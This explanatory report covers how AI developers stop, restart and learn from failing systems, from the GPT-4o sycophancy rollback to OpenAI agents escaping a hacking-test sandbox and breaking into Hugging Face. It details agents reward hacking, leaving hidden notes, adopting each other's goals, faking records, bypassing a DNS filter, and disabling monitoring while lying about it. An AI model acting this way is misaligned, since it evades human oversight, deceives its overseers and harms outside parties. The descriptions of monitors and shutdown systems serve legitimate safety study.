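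Independent experts could supply some of that skill. The EU has a scientific panel that can alert regulators to a dangerous general-purpose model, but it cannot on its own demand access to the model. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. It could give outsiders much better evidence, but it would depend on contracts with the companies being examined, and a right to publish would not let the evaluators order a stop.

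### When a stopped system may run again

Restarting an AI system should be a separate decision, as it is for a factory machine after an emergency stop. Perez found no law or policy in the survey that specifies who may make this decision, or on what evidence.

The return of Fable 5 followed a sensible order, though no statute required it. The government had identified a particular bypass, Anthropic built a defence against it, the government checked the defence, and access widened in stages. This was possible because both sides knew which fault had to be fixed. Setting a condition for restarting is much harder when the worry is that a model might be too capable, or might misbehave in ways nobody has identified.

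On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. OpenAI had promised in that policy to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, moved the model to isolated test environments, and continued development under those controls.

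OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a wider pause that month. For two weeks, the company suspended reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with restrictions on its cyber abilities. OpenAI therefore decided when to pause, what the pause covered and when it had done enough to continue.

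Anthropic also made these decisions for itself. *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts* (31 August 2026) reported that the company had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also disclosed that Anthropic had undone part of a model's training in February, after finding reward hacking, and had frozen some training environments in April. Anthropic had not announced either step at the time, so nobody outside the company could have questioned the decision to resume.

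OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported that month. By 28 September it had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

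A company's confidence is a weak condition for restarting, because the company loses money every day it waits and outsiders can't check whether its confidence is justified. A stronger condition would require the system to pass specified tests, with someone independent judging the results. Perez recommends that when a government orders a stop, it give its reasons, set the conditions for resuming, and specify who may certify that the company has met them. The order should also expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. Expiry protects a company from an order that officials forget or abuse. But if the fault is still there when the order lapses, a dangerous system could restart because of a missed deadline, so the government needs to begin its review well before then.

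The refund shop can follow similar steps without a lawyer. Before restarting its agent, it should find the fault, test the repair on the refunds that went wrong, and cancel any old payment instructions still waiting at the bank. Someone who did not make the repair should approve the restart. The agent could then handle small refunds first, with a clerk checking each one. A run of 300 correct refunds would be good evidence that the repair worked, but not proof, because if the old fault affected one refund in 100 and was still present, the agent would have about a 5% chance of such a run.

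None of this is possible if the stop destroyed the evidence. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs of what an agent did, and deleting a faulty model prevents anyone from testing it. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a stopped model's weights and operating records. The shop should also keep a copy of its agent's instructions, software version and logs outside the agent's reach.

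## How developers learn from failures after release

The shop would test whether the fault was gone before restarting a repaired agent. It is less clear what counts as repairing a language model. A chatbot may admit that it misread a customer's message, correct the mistake, and make it again an hour later with somebody else, whereas a clerk who learned of the same mistake would usually read the next message more carefully.

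### Why a correction in conversation doesn't last

When a user writes "No, the shop closes at six", the model can give the right closing time for the rest of the conversation. But its weights don't change, so the correction exists only in the text of that conversation and doesn't carry over to the next one or to other users. In a very long conversation, the software may also cut or summarise the early messages, which can remove the correction.

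A user's correction may eventually affect the weights of a later model. Some developers train later models on conversations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, depending on the user's settings. This can take months, and the correction is then one example among millions.

### Five ways to change what happens next time

A developer or a customer who wants a lasting change has several options. The times here are rough.

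| Change | How soon it works | Whom it reaches | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a note in the system's memory | At once | One user or organisation | A wrong note repeats the mistake in later conversations |
| Rewrite the standing instructions | Minutes to hours | Everyone using that service | The model may overlook them, or apply them where they don't fit |
| Add a filter | Hours to weeks | Everyone behind the filter | False alarms block legitimate requests |
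| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Everyone who gets the new version | The model may lose old skills or acquire new faults |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours to a day or so | Everyone on the faulty version | The update's improvements go too, and older faults return |

Memory and instructions add text that the model reads before it answers, so they don't fix the underlying fault. If the refund agent keeps confusing customers with the same surname, an instruction to compare card numbers may help within minutes, but the agent can lose track of it during a long job. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI changed one model's training after finding that the model remembered instructions less reliably in long runs.

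A filter is a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers, regardless of how the model would have responded. Its false alarms can obstruct legitimate work. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, it first sent records of the attack to commercial models for analysis. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

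### How retraining can undo earlier learning

Retraining changes weights that serve many purposes, so training on new material can overwrite an ability the network already had. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in small networks learning addition.

Training a model to correct one mistake can break a case it previously got right, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and both weights are 1. In an old case the inputs are 1 and 1, and the model correctly outputs 2. In a new case the inputs are 1 and 0, and the model outputs 1 when it should output 3. If the developer trains it on the new case alone, the delta rule raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is 0. The model now gets the new case right but outputs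 4 for the old one. Training on both cases together would have found weights of 3 and −1, which give the correct output for both.

The standard defence is therefore to mix old examples in with the new ones, which researchers call replay. The developer must have kept suitable old examples and know which abilities to protect.

### Tests that look for old faults

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work or brought back a previously fixed fault. Programmers have used such tests for decades, and AI developers also build them from failures. OpenAI describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote tests based on that behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, then restored access. According to HeadTopics'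 *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, OpenAI runs tests based on reproducible failures throughout development to catch known problems if they return.

Ordinary software gives the same result each time, but a language model may fail on only some attempts. If a fault appears once in every 200 answers, a test of 100 answers will probably miss it. Test results can also be misleading if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI found newer models were better at detecting tests.

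### Where continual learning stands in 2026

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from new experience without losing what it already knew. People learn this way, and a model that could do so safely might need correcting only once for each mistake.

Researchers have made progress on reducing how much a model forgets when it is retrained. A method that James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017 makes it harder for training to change the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on an older set of questions. Ordinary retraining cut its score by 89%, while changing only a small, carefully chosen set of weights cut it by 11%.

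In 2026, however, the big commercial models still appear to improve mainly through new versions with fixed weights, supplemented by saved notes. Forgetting is one reason, and testing is another. A developer can test one version before millions of people use it, but a model that changed after every conversation would soon differ from the version that passed. Users could also teach it bad habits on purpose. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations on Twitter, within a day of its launch because users had got it to post racist messages.

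### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an ordinary update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI published an explanation the following week. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the ratings could reward flattery.

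Before release, the update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy in its release process. It chose to trust the test results and the users' reactions over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

Users noticed within hours and posted examples online. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions as a quick, partial fix to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a more complete fix, restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, and it could not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

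OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy, allowed concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when its metrics looked good, and planned trials with volunteers before some launches. Some evidence suggests these changes worked. When it released GPT-5 that August, OpenAI reported that sycophantic answers to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. The company ran this test itself and had trained the model to be less sycophantic, so the result is better evidence about sycophancy than about other faults that the next update might introduce.

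### Investigating without blame

An organisation can fix a model and still repeat the mistake if it doesn't find out why its own people let the fault through. In a blameless investigation, investigators assume that those people acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for what made the mistake easy to make. After Knight Capital's loss, for example, it is more useful to ask why nobody else had to check the servers than to blame the technician who missed one, since the next technician could make the same slip. People are also more willing to explain what they did if they don't expect to lose their jobs for it. Most versions of the approach still allow punishment for recklessness or deliberate concealment.

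The aviation industry also learns from accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Two years later, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

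Such systems have a good reputation, but it is hard to establish whether they reduce repeat failures. The industry estimates that the risk of dying on an American airliner fell by about 83% between 1998 and 2008, but aircraft, training and cockpit warnings also improved over those years. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) studied American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that airlines had fewer accidents after they or other airlines had one. Airlines also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents without a clear warning of serious danger.

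The evidence from hospitals is weaker. Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues (2015) reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting and found some changes in procedures but little sign that patients did better. There is stronger evidence for debriefs, in which a group discusses an event soon after it happens. A 2013 review by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli estimated that well-run debriefs improve performance by roughly a quarter, though mostly on tasks that people repeat often. Reports are therefore of little use until somebody acts on them, though none of these studies involved AI developers.

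### Incident databases and reporting duties

AI has no equivalent of the aviation system. Public databases mostly collect news stories, so they miss whatever companies don't disclose, and early accounts can mislead. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in one such database, lists the cloud company Modal among the victims of a breach. OpenAI later reported that its agents had exploited a Modal customer's application and that Modal's own platform was intact.

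Laws can require developers to report incidents that never make the news. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. For high-risk systems, the usual limit will be 15 days, or ten if somebody may have died. California gives developers of large models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but defines these mainly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover" a case in which OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites without permission. As with near misses in aviation, other developers can learn from such a case only if somebody is required or willing to report it.

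### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented example so far of how an AI developer notices, traces and learns from a failure. Hugging Face hosts models and data for much of the AI industry. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with the ExploitGym test, in a sandbox meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. Agents escaped through a server that supplied them with software packages, left each other messages on the same server, and broke into Hugging Face to look for help with their tasks.

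The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another during training, then reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the notes and going online |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during a test | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
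| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package server, which crashed | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Got online again and started a new message board | Testing continued |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 17 July | Were still active inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
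| 19 July | Took control of a research cluster | An alert sounded at 12:03 (UTC), and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when the language models it uses to sort through security alerts picked out a pattern that revealed the attack. Other models then reconstructed events from more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it could tell that AI agents had carried it out but not whose they were.

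OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise that its own agents were responsible, and it needed help from the victim, Hugging Face. While cleaning up its network, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the login details had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own records. Neither company could have been as sure who was responsible from its own evidence alone.

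The longer delay came before the break-in. Eight weeks passed between the internal team's first sighting in May and the discovery on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. The on-call staff in June knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but the leaders who handled the crash in July did not understand that agents were coordinating through it. They treated the crash as a security fault in one server and fixed that server. Similarly, Madsen and colleagues found that airlines did not learn from near misses in which nothing seemed very dangerous at the time.

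Rebuilding the server deleted the old message board but did not change the model's weights. OpenAI had trained its main research model during the weeks when agents were already leaving notes and getting online, and later found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The new agents were therefore more likely to build another message board.

### What the investigations concluded

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August and blamed four behaviors of the agents: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also admitted that it had run these tests without the safeguards it uses on its public products. In preliminary experiments, adding the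 instructions and software that surround ChatGPT made attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less frequent.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The three estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

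That conclusion affects the choice of remedy. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions, which suggests that developers should hide the solutions better, but this would not have deterred agents that already had them. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible addresses both motives.

The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and they praised the company's cooperation. But they had agreed not to examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's response or its planned repairs, so nobody independent assessed the eight weeks of missed warnings. They also could not run the main model. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to do so, and to search the training data for similar behaviour. Two weeks later, US senator Richard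 Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI to complain about reports that it had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Blumenthal, 2026).

The investigators also had more material than people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warned that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. Some agents had also faked entries in their own records in at least 7% of the transcripts. The fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot, but skilful ones would have been harder to find.

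### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI immediately stopped the tests, locked away the main model's weights and removed the package server from the sandboxes. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every job using that family of models, but it found another copy running on 29 July.

OpenAI made other changes to address the causes. It put more barriers between its sandboxes and the internet, so that one broken service would not be enough for an escape. It began training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. A monitor that reads models' reasoning now covers all training and testing in which OpenAI's most capable models use tools. If the monitor raises a severe alert, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. New rules specify who must respond, who can stop a run and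 who can approve a restart.

OpenAI estimates that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company already knew what had happened when it tested the monitor. Alerts had sounded on 27 June and 5 July, and staff had let the tests continue or restart. The 30-minute rule may therefore matter more than the monitor, because responders who are uncertain can no longer leave a run going.

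The first reports were incomplete. In early September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) then reported that the agents had used more than ten other websites. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary commitment to disclose such cases, along with six reports of them.

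### Whether the lessons held

Four days later, an OpenAI research model in training also escaped. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

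Detection time had therefore fallen from weeks to minutes, but stopping the model was still too slow, and it kept going for five times as long as the 30-minute rule should have allowed. In both cases, the agents escaped through a service that the sandbox needed for ordinary work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements made after July were insufficient.

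This time OpenAI did more than close the gap. When it resumed training on 1 October, it kept the models off the internet altogether. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026) describes the replacement as an "offline world" of stored web pages. This removes a class of escape routes, although Anthropic doubts that stored pages can faithfully reproduce complex research on the live web.

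The company also replaced the failed shutdown mechanism with a system called Control Room. The software that runs a model must now receive permission before producing each answer, and it receives none if someone has stopped the job. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a stop takes at most 35 seconds, and that if Control Room breaks down, the models it covers stop too. If detection had still taken 15 minutes, the September run would have ended in under 16 minutes instead of 165, with almost all of that time spent noticing the problem and deciding to act.

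OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September is more encouraging. In April 2025, the company had released an update to GPT-4o although its testers were uneasy. This time it cancelled the launch after internal tests reportedly showed more deception than in earlier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. But OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny by then, so we can't tell whether it would have made the same decision under less scrutiny.

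In October, agents twice disabled parts of the monitoring that many of these repairs depend on. On 3 October, a staff member told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to send any messages about a task, and the agent used this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October and said that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). The company is making the monitoring harder to disable. The July incident had already shown that agents will tamper with controls they can reach, but agents doing ordinary programming work could still reach the monitoring.

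OpenAI at least published the October cases within three weeks, whereas outsiders had to uncover the wiki episode. But more disclosure makes progress harder to judge, because a company that monitors more runs and reports more of what it finds will appear to have more incidents, even if its agents are behaving better. To tell whether failures are becoming rarer, outsiders would also need to know how many runs the company monitored and what share of planted faults its monitors caught.
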